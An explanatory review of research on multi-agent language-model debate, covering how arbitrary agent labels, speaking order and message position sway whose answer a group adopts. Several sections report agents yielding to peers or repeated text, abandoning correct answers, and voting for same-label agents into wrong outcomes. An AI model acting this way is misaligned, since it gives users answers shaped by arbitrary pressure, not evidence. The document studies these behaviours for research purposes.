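# How arbitrary labels and speaking order shape authority among LLM agents

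## How language-model agents share a conversation

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it. An agent is one instance of such a model that takes part in a discussion under its own prompt, the instructions and background that a developer places at the start of its text. Since about 2023, researchers and software companies have been putting several agents on the same question. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a rule then combines their final answers. This is usually called multi-agent debate, and people have tried it on arithmetic, exam questions and the grading of other models' writing. It is appealing because one agent may catch a mistake that another has made.

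Each agent in such a group has a name or number and a place in the speaking order, and its messages appear at some position in the text that the others read. In experiments, these details can change whose answer the group adopts, even though they have no bearing on who is right. The results differ on whether coming first or last is an advantage. Knowing how messages pass between agents helps make sense of these findings.

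### A peer is a piece of text

An agent has a single run of text, called its context, and other agents exist for it only as words in that text. For Agent 2 to "hear" Agent 1, a program has to copy Agent 1's message into Agent 2's context. Whoever writes the program must therefore decide whether the message goes above or below the others and how to mark it as Agent 1's. People in a meeting settle the order and source of messages without noticing, because they can see and hear each other speak.

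The transcript is the record of earlier messages that an agent reads before it answers. A message's label is the number, letter or name attached to it. A label is arbitrary if the developer assigned it without regard to the agent's ability, knowledge or role.

Labels have practical uses. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that simulates bargaining, bail hearings and auctions with GPT-4 agents. They gave every agent a random name because agents did better when they could address one another, though they report no figure for the gain. AG2, a framework for building groups of agents, rejects a group chat in which two agents share a name, since the software uses names to pick speakers and route messages. So most transcripts carry labels of some kind, whether or not anyone considered their effect.

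### Speaking in turn and answering in parallel

Agents can respond to what the others have just said only if they speak one at a time, so one of them has to go first. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents. As Manning and colleagues point out, three agents can speak in 3! = 6 orders and four in 4! = 24; for six agents there are 720. Human groups work out who talks next as they go along, but Manning and colleagues wrote six turn-taking rules for their agents and let a model choose one for each scenario. Two of the rules are a fixed order and a random one. In another two, a central figure, such as an auctioneer, alternates with the other agents. In the last two, a separate coordinator model either names the next speaker or collects a private reply from every agent and adds one of them to the transcript.

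All of these are sequential protocols, in which agents speak one after another and each sees the earlier messages from that round. The alternative is a simultaneous protocol, in which all agents answer in parallel and see one another's answers only in the next round.

The original debate design, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), was simultaneous. Three copies of the model behind ChatGPT answered a question separately, then each received the other two answers in its context and gave an updated answer. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among agents that never read one another's answers was right 69.0% of the time, and debate was right 81.8% of the time. Reading the other answers evidently helped more than counting them. But Du and colleagues also found the agents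 rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback, and saw groups settle with full confidence on a wrong answer. When agents give way this easily, labels and speaking order can influence whom they give way to.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, put both protocols into one system. Their agents were referees who compared two chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions, and they could talk in three modes:

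- **One-by-one:** the agents take turns in a set order, and each reads what the earlier ones have said.
- **Simultaneous-talk:** the agents write in parallel, which Chan and colleagues introduced "to nullify the impact of the speaking order".
- **Simultaneous-talk-with-summarizer:** another model condenses each round, and the agents read the summary.

With three ChatGPT agents and two rounds, the one-by-one mode matched the human verdict on 60% of questions and the other two modes on 55% each, against 53.8% for a single agent. The gap between 60% and 55% is only four of the 80 questions, so it is weak evidence for taking turns. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) still uses the same three modes as its debate settings.

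### Three ways to finish

A discussion also needs a way to end. The agents commonly vote, let a judge decide, or keep talking until enough agents agree.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared voting with consensus while holding everything else fixed. They tested four voting rules, in which each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved any number of answers, or divided 25 points among them. They also tested three thresholds for consensus: more than half of the agents, more than two thirds, and all of them. With a small Llama 3 model, voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks.

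In Kaesberg and colleagues' consensus set-up, the agents replied in turn, and each indicated whether it agreed with the previous message. Groups finished after an average of 1.42 rounds, compared with 3.38 for voting. Few alternatives may be proposed after an early answer before the discussion ends, though the study did not test this.

An agent that judges a debate is also a language model reading text. In AgentScope's *Multiagent Debate*, a worked example for developers, a moderator reads both debaters' answers after each round, decides which is correct, and ends the debate if it has found the answer. The labels and print order the developer chose can therefore influence the moderator as well as the debaters.

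Even when ordinary code counts the agents' votes, the order of their answers can decide the result. In the code that Du and colleagues published, the function that finds the most common answer breaks ties by keeping the earliest one in the list. The arithmetic script runs with two agents. If they still disagree at the end, and the script can read a number from both, it uses the first agent's answer as the group's.

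### One round, as each agent reads it

An invented example helps show how the protocols differ. The agents are asked how many packs of six pens a school must buy to get 40 pens. The correct answer is seven. When each answers alone, Agent 1 rounds down and answers six, while Agents 2 and 3 answer seven.

| Agent about to write | Text it reads in round one, sequential protocol | Text it reads in round two, simultaneous protocol |
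|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | The question | The question, its own "6 packs", then "7 packs" from Agent 2, then "7 packs" from Agent 3 |
| Agent 2 | The question, then "6 packs" from Agent 1 | The question, its own "7 packs", then "6 packs" from Agent 1, then "7 packs" from Agent 3 |
| Agent 3 | The question, then "6 packs" from Agent 1, then whatever Agent 2 wrote after reading that | The question, its own "7 packs", then "6 packs" from Agent 1, then "7 packs" from Agent 2 |

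In the simultaneous protocol, all three agents answer before reading each other's messages, and the correct answer, seven, leads two to one. That majority may never appear in the sequential protocol, because if Agent 2 defers to Agent 1, Agent 3 reads two messages in favor of six and none in favor of seven.

Three separate factors favor Agent 1 in the sequential column, and they are easy to confuse. The first is its label, "1". The second is its speaking turn, or when it writes relative to the others, which determines whose messages it has seen. The third is its display position, or where its message appears in the text that another agent or a judge reads.

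A developer could change the agents' labels, their speaking order, or the display position of their messages without changing the other two. Swapping the tags "Agent 1" and "Agent 3" changes only the labels. Moving Agent 2's finished message above Agent 1's in the text that Agent 3 reads changes only the display position.

Changing only the speaking turn takes more care. Agent 2 would have to write first and Agent 1 second, with the program still printing Agent 1's message on top for Agent 3. The messages would probably change too, because Agent 1 would now have read Agent 2's answer before writing its own. An experiment can swap labels or positions without changing any message, but swapping turns usually changes the content, so any experiment on speaking order has to account for this.

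### Why one setting tends to move all three

Three agents can be labelled in six ways and can speak in six orders. If they all read the messages in the same sequence, there are also six print orders, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Software that both numbers the agents and prints their messages in speaking order can produce only six of these, or just one if the list of agents is never reshuffled.

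In the agent framework AG2, the round-robin setting has agents speak in the order the developer lists them. *RoundRobinSwarm*, a component of the Swarms framework, also follows the developer's list, using the same order on every loop. Earlier versions shuffled the agents at random each time, but the developers removed the shuffle. Each agent reads the whole conversation so far, with the speaker's name in front of every message from a peer. The documentation advises developers that "the opener sets the framing for everyone after".

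The order of the list can also determine which agent speaks more. An example in Microsoft's *Group Chat* puts a writer and a reviewer on a round-robin schedule with at most five turns. If the writer goes first and all five turns are used, the writer speaks three times and the reviewer twice.

Suppose a researcher moves an agent from the top of the list to the bottom, and its answer then prevails less often. In code of this kind, the move changes the agent's speaking turn and display position, and also its label if the labels are numbers that follow the list. The result shows that the agent's place on the list matters, but not which of these changes caused the drop. Counterbalancing, which gives each agent every place on the list equally often, would average out the combined effect but would not separate the effects of speaking turn, display position and label.

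When agents reply simultaneously, none of them speaks first, but their replies still appear in some order in the text. In the simultaneous mode of Chan and colleagues, the program collects the replies from Agent 1 to the last agent and adds them to every agent's history in that order, so Agent 1's reply comes first. In the published code of Du and colleagues, each agent also reads its peers' answers in list order, with its own left out. In a group of three, Agent 1's answer therefore comes first for both of its readers and Agent 3's comes last for both, while Agent 2's comes first for Agent 1 and last for Agent 3.

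Removing numbers from the agents' labels doesn't entirely keep them out of the text either. Du and colleagues printed every peer's solution to the grade-school math problems under the same label, "One agent solution", but in their sample debates the models still wrote of "the first solution" and "the second agent". Without numbered labels, models may number the agents by the order in which their solutions appear.

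### When a turn is also a job

Sometimes a developer wants the first speaker to lead. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three and six agents that gather resources or push blocks in simple game worlds. In the chain arrangement, agents speak in order before they commit to a plan, and the prompt assigns duties by position. The first speaker is told to "set the initial direction and strategy for the team", the middle speakers to build on the discussion, and the final speaker to make a decision that takes in all viewpoints. In another arrangement, one agent is named leader and the rest are instructed to wait for its directives and follow them.

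Yang and colleagues deliberately wrote that kind of authority into the instructions, where every agent could act on it and any outsider can read it. An artifact, by contrast, is an unintended difference in outcome that comes from the set-up rather than from the content of what the agents said. One example is when the first speaker prevails even though all the agents have the same prompt.

Yang and colleagues report that agents in the chain tended to follow earlier speakers and were slower to turn to new resources or more valuable tasks. Three-agent teams of GPT-5.4 averaged a score of 181.6 in the chain, against 809.0 when each agent worked alone. Part of that loss arose because the game pauses while the agents talk but the clock keeps running. Speaking order itself may well have contributed to the deference, but the first speakers had been told to set the direction, and the comparison was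 with agents that didn't talk at all. A chain with neutral prompts would have tested the effect of speaking order itself.

Much software falls somewhere in between. Swarms gives no agent command over another, but before each turn it sends the agent its position in the order and a request to build on what the previous speaker said. If later agents in such a group go along with earlier ones, they do so partly because of this request.

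## What counts as authority and how it is measured

An agent has authority over another if the other would have answered or acted differently without it. This definition is broader than the everyday one because the agent doesn't have to be appointed or respected.

Authority is separate from being right. When a group adopts its best member's answer, it may do so only because the answer is good. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task that has no right answer. Each agent started with its memory filled with a meaningless string ("fmhja" for agents running the model Opus, "hdsad" for Sonnet, "vokhg" for Haiku), and the agents passed strings to one another until the population settled on one. Most often it settled on the string that the strongest model had started with, so some agents had more influence than others even though no string was more correct.

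A persuasive argument should work about as well whoever sends it, so if an agent's influence disappears when the same words arrive under another name, the influence did not come from the words. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested the effect of messages with no sender at all. Six small open-weight models answered a question, were shown six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and then answered again. With no speaker named, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 57.4% when the lines came from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 10.3% when the models were simply asked to double-check, with no inserted answer. Six unanimous lines are strong pressure, but most of the apparent conformity to peers in this set-up was a response to repeated text.

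Issuing instructions isn't authority either, because other agents can ignore them. Yang and colleagues prompted some agents to wait for a leader's directives, but the leader has power only to the extent that those agents comply. An agent that never gives instructions can still decide the outcome if the others copy it.

Power over agents' actions can also differ from power over their answers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents receive prompts stating which model family they belong to, sometimes falsely, and both answer a question and vote for a leader. In one transcript, an agent labeled "Gemma" keeps its correct answer but votes for another agent labeled Gemma, giving the shared label as its reason. In a second, an agent with the correct answer votes for a member of its own family that has the wrong one. A round later it adopts the wrong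 answer too, and the group eventually elects that candidate and answers wrongly. These are single transcripts, but recording only answers would have missed the label's effect in the first.

### The invariance test

To find out whether an outcome is an artifact, a researcher can keep the agents and their messages fixed, permute the labels or the display positions, and see whether the outcome changes. Let x be the question, m the agents' finished messages, ℓ the assignment of labels to messages and d the order in which the messages appear. Let P(y | x, m, ℓ, d) be the probability that the group or judge ends up with outcome y. The outcome is free of label effects if, for every permutation π and every y,

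P(y | x, m, πℓ, d) = P(y | x, m, ℓ, d)

and free of display-position effects if

P(y | x, m, ℓ, πd) = P(y | x, m, ℓ, d).

In the question about packs of pens, the first condition fails if a judge picks "6 packs" when that message is tagged "Agent 1" but picks "7 packs" when the tags of Agents 1 and 3 are swapped. The researcher has to record the outcome as "6 packs" rather than "Agent 1's answer", or the swap itself will look like a change in the judge's choice. The researcher also has to update any labels mentioned within the messages, such as "I agree with Agent 2", to match the new tags. The test applies only to arbitrary labels, because a reader may have good reason to use a label that carries real information about an agent's reliability.

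A group of language models may not meet these conditions. A sum or an average is the same whatever the order of the numbers, but as *MOC* (2026) points out, a language model reads messages in sequence, and their order can change its reply. Withholding labels from a model ensures that they can't affect its answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a decision model, VON, that gave one of two definitions a probability of 0.914100 under all five labelings tried. The software sends VON only the definitions and uses the labels only to look up the result.

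*PEAR* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds the condition into a debate procedure that chooses which agents criticize which in each round. The paper proves that renaming the agents simply renames the connections between them. The final answers stay the same only if the agents' revisions don't depend on names either. The paper's theorem on accuracy assumes this, but the assumption may not hold when a prompt prints "Agent 1" above a message.

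Because the condition is about probabilities, one swap is weak evidence. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) relabeled the options of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 right both before and after, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when they sent the original prompt a second time, so only the excess over repetition can count as an effect of the labels. That excess averaged 6.7 answers per hundred across 18 model versions and 0.7 across a different set of 13 versions run with other settings.

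The GPT-4o case also shows why stable accuracy is weak evidence of invariance. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) calls its method "permutation invariant" because accuracy was 86.9% with the agents in random order and 87.2% in the main setting. These figures suggest that order has little effect on accuracy, but they don't show whether the method gave the same answers in both settings, or whether an agent's answer prevailed as often from every position in the order.

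Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a version of the test on debate messages. In their debates, each agent reads its own previous response and those of its peers. They swapped the text in the slot marked as the agent's own with the text in a disagreeing peer's slot, without changing the wording of either response. Separately, they moved the "own" slot above or below the others, so the effects of label and position can be compared. They measured the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two competing answers. Marking a text as the agent's own raised this log ratio by 0.749 on Qwen3.5-9B, 1.086 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.302 on Gemma-4-E4B, which multiplies the ratio itself by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving the slot changed the ratio by roughly 3% at most, so in this set-up the label mattered far more than its position.

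### Why speaking turns are harder to test

The test depends on holding the messages m fixed, which a change of speaking order usually makes impossible. For a speaking order s, the probability of an outcome is a sum over all the transcripts that the order might produce:

P(y | x, s) = Σ P(m | x, s) × P(y | x, m, s)

Changing s changes both factors. In the pens example, if Agent 3 opens instead of Agent 1, Agent 1 may read "7 packs", correct itself and never write "6 packs". The group's answer improves, but that could be because the first speaker has special influence or because a wrong argument was never made.

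*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) acknowledges that its comparison of speaking orders measures the total effect, including changes in what the agents go on to write. A developer choosing an order needs to know this total, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the turn itself. Freezing the messages and rearranging them would satisfy the invariance test, but the experiment would then measure the effect of display position.

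When agents see a long history, a difference in round four may come from any earlier turn. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) therefore gives its agents no memory of their own responses and shows them only the previous round, without marking which response was theirs. This lets the experimenters vary only an identity label, but it also makes the discussion less like those people run in practice, where agents usually remember what they said.

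The effect of speaking order is also hard to measure when the agents are identical. If two copies of one model have the same prompt, swapping which one speaks first changes nothing a researcher can observe. The researcher has to record what each copy would have answered alone, then track those answers through the debate.

### Influence share

Xu and colleagues do this by asking each model the question outside the debate. Their groups have one stronger agent and two weaker ones, and the two weaker ones are copies of the same model and count as one side. Let S be the stronger side's answer when alone, W the weaker side's, and F the group's final answer. The stronger side's influence share is

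(number of questions where S ≠ W and F = S) ÷ (number of questions where S ≠ W and F is either S or W)

The two sides' shares add up to 100%. The measure leaves out questions on which the sides agreed from the start, because the final answer can't show which side prevailed. It also leaves out debates that end on an answer neither side began with. About 45% of the questions in Xu and colleagues' experiments remained after both exclusions. Xu and colleagues take each side's starting answer from what it answered alone, not from its first answer in the debate, because a second speaker's first answer may already reflect what the first speaker wrote.

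Suppose, to invent a case, that such a group debates 20 questions.

| Questions | Stronger side alone | Weaker side alone | Group's final answer | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | A | Any | No |
| 6 | A | B | A | Yes, for the stronger side |
| 3 | A | B | B | Yes, for the weaker side |
| 2 | A | B | C | No |

The stronger side's influence share is 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, and the weaker side's is 33%. Suppose the agents debate the same questions in another speaking order, and the 11 disagreements end with A four times, B twice and C five times. The stronger side's share is 4 ÷ 6, also 67%, even though its answer is now the final one in only four of the 11 disagreements, down from six. The share stays the same because it excludes questions that end with a third answer. Comparisons of two orders should therefore report the number of third answers beside the shares.

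A 50% share is also not a neutral benchmark, because the stronger side may win 67% of the time by being right more often. The effect of speaking order is how far that share moves when the order changes and the models and questions stay the same. A higher share for the stronger agent doesn't always make the group more accurate, either. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger agent to be less agreeable, its share was 68.38% and the group's accuracy was 68.08%. When they also prompted the weaker agents to be more agreeable, the share rose to 71.43% but accuracy fell to 67.23%.

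Influence share tracks answers without measuring whether any agent changed its mind. Conformity and obstinacy, by contrast, describe individual agents. Conformity is how often an agent that disagrees with a peer adopts the peer's earlier answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. With all of these measures, an agent that moves toward a peer's answer might have done so without the peer's influence.

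### Agents that change their answers without any peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often agents change their answers with and without seeing their peers' responses. They gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and followed up 1,040 on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. Agents changed their answers in 36.98% of pairs when they reconsidered without seeing their peers' responses, 46.85% when they read their peers' answers, and 50.56% when they also read their peers' reasoning.

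The middle figure, nearly half, includes changes that peers may not have caused, since 55.1% of them came from agents that also changed their answer when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. Hao and colleagues therefore excluded every pair that was unstable without peers. Of the 3,277 that remained, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer on seeing it, which they call strict conformity. Of these switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another.

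The 29.3% could be too low, because the definition excludes agents that waver on their own, and those may be the easiest for a peer to sway. It could also be too high, because one request to reconsider won't catch every unstable agent, and some of those it misses will land on a peer's answer by chance. The baseline also depends on how the request is worded. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, asking an agent to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while asking it to reconsider changed 16.7%.

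Models differ even more. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.83%, after seeing its peers' answers, so subtracting the no-peer rate would give a negative peer effect. A conformity rate also doesn't show which peer an agent yields to. Hao and colleagues found that shuffling the order of peer answers on GPQA-Diamond lowered strict conformity only from 29.15% to 27.22%, but the overall rate could stay level even if shuffling changed which peer's answer agents adopted.

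*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses a similar control for open-ended discussion. In a solo run, an agent receives only its own earlier text, so any drift in its position comes from the model itself.

Batra and colleagues used a control of this kind to find out when agents settle on a changed answer. Their reflection condition gives agents the same questions and the same number of rounds but removes the peers' responses. They took the responses in which an agent changed its answer and forced the agent to answer before it had written any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the agent already gave the new answer in 65.4% of the changes in debate, against 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% against 35.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% against 12.6% on Gemma-4-E4B. Many agents in debate had therefore settled on the new answer by the time they finished reading, before they wrote any reasoning.

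This is good evidence that reading peers' messages has an effect that reconsidering alone does not, but it doesn't show that agents defer to a label or a rank. The percentages cover only answers that changed, so they don't measure how often agents give way. The agents had also just read their peers' arguments, so an agent may settle early because the argument was good. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning in a message accounted for 69% of the combined effect of its answer and reasoning.

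In some debates, agents rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, put 50 survey questions about political and social issues to groups of two or three agents and told them, turn by turn, to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The agents reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. But in the two-agent debates they changed their answers in only 4.1–5.2% of turns, and across all the groups 92.2–96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose whatever they had just read. Their partners then changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

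The two studies sampled very different situations, which may explain why these rates differ from the 46.85% that Hao and colleagues found. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which copies of one model had already disagreed, where answers are presumably uncertain. Qian's agents often had nothing to disagree about. Even with no instruction on tone, they strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they received. Opinion questions also have no correct answer that an argument could reveal. Qian's results do rule out polite agreement as a measure of authority, since agents can endorse a peer's message and keep their own answer.

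### Whether hierarchy arises by itself

In a group, copies of one model with the same prompt differ only in their labels, turns, display positions and random sampling. Random sampling can produce a leader in a single run, if one agent happens to win an early exchange and the others build on its answer, but it wouldn't consistently favor the same agent across runs. If four identical agents hold 100 separate discussions and "Agent 1" leads in 60 of them, the label or the place in the order is almost certainly responsible.

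*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looked for such patterns over many turns of discussion, on both factual and subjective questions. Groups of identical models showed no consistent hierarchy. In mixed groups, deference appeared only under specific conditions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred to smaller ones more often when the experimenters rotated the answers, so model size can't be the only explanation. The finding on identical models fits the argument from symmetry, but it doesn't show that labels and positions are harmless, because their effects can cancel out when an agent has a favored position in some discussions and an unfavorable one in others.

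A claim that hierarchy has emerged among agents should therefore include a record of who leads when the labels and speaking order change. If the same model keeps the lead, as it mostly did with the strings in *Who Is the Influencer?*, the likely cause is a difference between the models. If the lead stays with a label or a place in the speaking order, the hierarchy is an artifact of the setup.

When agents form a structure, its rigidity also matters. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents that organized themselves formed at most two layers of management, even in groups of 64, and invented new roles for each task instead of settling into fixed positions. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a "proto-hierarchy" among instances of a single model, but the instances had different prompts, and the system gave them followers, visible scores and a ranking. The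 paper acknowledges that these features may have produced the hierarchy and proposes repeating the interaction without the visible scores.

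## What an agent's number or name does on its own

The simplest way to test a label's effect is to offer a choice between options that differ only in their labels. Satla and Nagaraj asked models to pick one of four identifiers (ZK, MP, RV or QT) and stated in the prompt that the identifiers meant nothing. They asked each model 50 times, varying the order of the identifiers.

Cohere Command showed a label preference, picking RV in 47 of its 48 usable replies. The option it chose was first on the list 10 times, second 15 times, third 13 times and fourth 10 times. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 replies, which is a position preference, so it chose RV only the 11 times that RV was listed first.

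Satla and Nagaraj express the strength of a preference as its distance from an even split. If the four options receive shares p₁ to p₄ of the choices, the distance is

½ × (|p₁ − ¼| + |p₂ − ¼| + |p₃ − ¼| + |p₄ − ¼|)

This is 0 when each option gets a quarter of the choices and 0.75 when one option gets them all. Counting each model's replies once by label and once by position gives these distances:

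| Model | By label | By position |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Grok 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

If RV had always been listed first, both models would have chosen it almost every time, and nobody could have told the two habits apart. Researchers studying agents face the same problem when software always prints Agent 1's message first.

### Uneven choices and wrong answers

Such preferences are common. Satla and Nagaraj tested 59 model versions, with each test covering one version, one task and one set of labels. Choices were uneven in 55% of tests with arbitrary identifiers (199 of 363), 79% with labels that suggest an order, such as A1 (245 of 309), and 78% with familiar words such as "risky" (299 of 381). Agent numbers most resemble the ordered labels.

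Models did not all have the same position bias, though. In 711 tests of position, they picked the first option clearly more than a quarter of the time in 266 and clearly less in 211. Low numbers have no general advantage either. When Satla and Nagaraj asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, 38 of 43 versions answered 7 most often, and a version's most frequent number made up 94% of its answers on average. A model asked to pick one of ten numbered agents at random might therefore pick Agent 7, although they did not test that.

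A model that always answers RV has followed its instructions, because every option was acceptable and the prompt did not require an even spread. Satla and Nagaraj also requested a temperature of 0, at which a model gives its most probable reply instead of sampling among several. At that setting, even a slight lean toward RV can produce RV nearly every time.

Most models also dropped these habits when they had a better basis for choosing. In one task, each option came with a visible score and the model had to pick the highest. The 24 versions with enough usable replies picked correctly 93% of the time on average.

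Questions with a correct answer are a harder test, and on these, relabeling the options did change some answers, including some of GPT-4o's. In the two groups of versions mentioned earlier, reordering the options had about the same effect as relabeling them, changing 8.2 and 0.6 more answers per hundred than repetition alone did. In a third group, of ten versions, relabeling changed 11.8 more answers per hundred than repetition, and reordering changed 16.6 more.

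On the 50 questions with an objective answer, reordering changed 113 of the third group's 500 answers, compared with 26 when Satla and Nagaraj repeated the question unchanged. Of those 113 changes, 48 corrected a wrong answer and 33 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A preference among meaningless labels is therefore a reason to suspect that a model's answers will change with the labels, but it doesn't show how many will change or whether they will become more or less accurate.

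### When the labels belong to players or forecasters

Favoring one player number can be a weakness in games where opponents can exploit a predictable choice. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Werewolf, played by language-model agents, in which two hidden werewolves try to eliminate five villagers. On the first night, the werewolves must choose a victim without knowing the others' roles. One villager, the Doctor, can protect one player each night, so the werewolves do best to choose at random. An agent built on a plain language model clearly favored killing Player 0, and a Doctor could have exploited that by always protecting Player 0.

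Such habits persisted even when the model worked out the right policy. In a simpler test of 100 rock-paper-scissors games, GPT-4 reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but it still favored rock. Having the Werewolf agent list several different actions and then pick one also made little difference. It won 23% of its games as a villager and 61% as a werewolf, compared with 22% and 61% when it proposed only one action. When a small network trained on the game chose the action instead, the win rates rose to 30% and 70%, and the first-night kills were spread almost evenly.

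The Werewolf result is mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. Its cause is also unclear. Player 0 has the lowest number but would normally also come first in a numbered list of players, so the agent may have had the same bias as Grok 3 or as Cohere Command. The agent also singled out Player 0 as a victim rather than giving that player authority.

In a later check, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found no effect of arbitrary names. Eight models saw ten past predictions from each of two forecasters, along with the actual outcomes, and were asked to bet $100 on one of the two. In each trial, one forecaster had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each forecaster had the better record in half of the trials.

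In a task on predicting whether offenders would reoffend, the forecasters were named "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", and the models bet on A 50% of the time. In a task on students' performance, the names were the random strings "g31XK" and "ELeyT". ELeyT drew 52% of the bets after the researchers excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored it. Bo and colleagues think GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference arose by chance.

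The check is only partly reassuring. An average of 50% across eight models could hide one model leaning toward A and another toward B. The models also had a track record to go on, and a gap between 90% and 50% is a good reason to ignore a name. When two agents disagree about a hard question, a reader often has much less evidence for choosing between them, so a weak preference for a name would be more likely to affect the choice.

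Meaningful labels did affect the same kind of bet. In Bo and colleagues' main experiment, one forecaster was "the algorithm" and the other a human expert, such as a cardiologist. Each was again the better forecaster half the time, but the models, which dated from 2024, bet on the algorithm in 52.8% to 69.9% of trials, depending on the task. Llama 3 8B always chose the algorithm when the task was to predict reoffending. Yet the same models rated human experts higher when asked directly how much they trusted each. When Bo and colleagues repeated the bets in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, these picked the better forecaster more often, and the remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance.

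None of these experiments applies the invariance test to agents' numbers by moving them from message to message while speaking turn and display position stay fixed. Satla and Nagaraj moved labels this way, but among answer options. Bo and colleagues' forecasters had names but took no part in a conversation. In Hu and Qu's study of repeated wrong answers, "Person 1" to "Person 6" all gave the same answer, so the study could not show whether one number was more persuasive than another. These studies therefore don't show whether the same argument in the same place on the page persuades a reader more when it is labeled "Agent 1" than when it is labeled "Agent 3".

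### Why a group might pick the lowest number

Choosing a leader differs from choosing an answer, because any leader may do. Suppose that four copies of one model have to appoint one of themselves. If they have no names and all reason alike, they will all volunteer or all decline. They could leave it to chance, with each of n agents volunteering with probability 1/n. The probability that exactly one volunteers is then

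n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is 42% for four agents and 38% for 16. If the agents have numbers and all follow the rule "the lowest number leads", they succeed every time without exchanging a message. A preference for Agent 1 is sensible here, and it implies nothing about Agent 1's judgment.

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for groups of agents that includes leader election as one of its five tasks. The agents have first names, such as Emily and Zach, and each can exchange messages only with its neighbors in a network of 4, 8 or 16 agents. After enough rounds for information to cross the network, each agent answers whether it is the leader, and the group succeeds only if exactly one says yes.

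Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 96%, Llama 4 Scout in 38% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 19%. Volunteering at random would succeed about 40% of the time across the three network sizes, so the weakest groups did no better after several rounds of talk than they could have without talking. The score is the same whichever agent wins, so it doesn't show whether some names win more often.

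Agents sometimes invent numbers when they have none. In another of the benchmark's tasks, agents must sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbors are in the same group. Henry, an agent running on o4-mini, reasoned privately that the agents needed some way to decide who would choose first, so it opened by announcing "PRIORITY: 42" and asking its neighbors for their numbers. Kyle guessed the purpose and picked 7, but Joseph and Rachel both ended up with 17, and Richard opted out. Some agents never adopted the plan, and three of them in the end chose different groups from the ones they had announced. Fixed, unique numbers assigned by the developer would have prevented the duplicate, but not the other problems.

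A convention also works only if everyone assumes the same one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied pairs of agents that must coordinate without agreeing on anything beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and let Bob see the animal.

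When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs that play this game, many made the first signal mean cat because "cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically. Some treated "on" as the first signal, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Changing the language can also reverse the order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Choosing the safe option would have given every pair 5 points.

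Agents are less likely to disagree about the order of numbers than of names, because 1 comes before 2 in any language. But one agent may still rank the lowest number first while another treats a high number as high priority.

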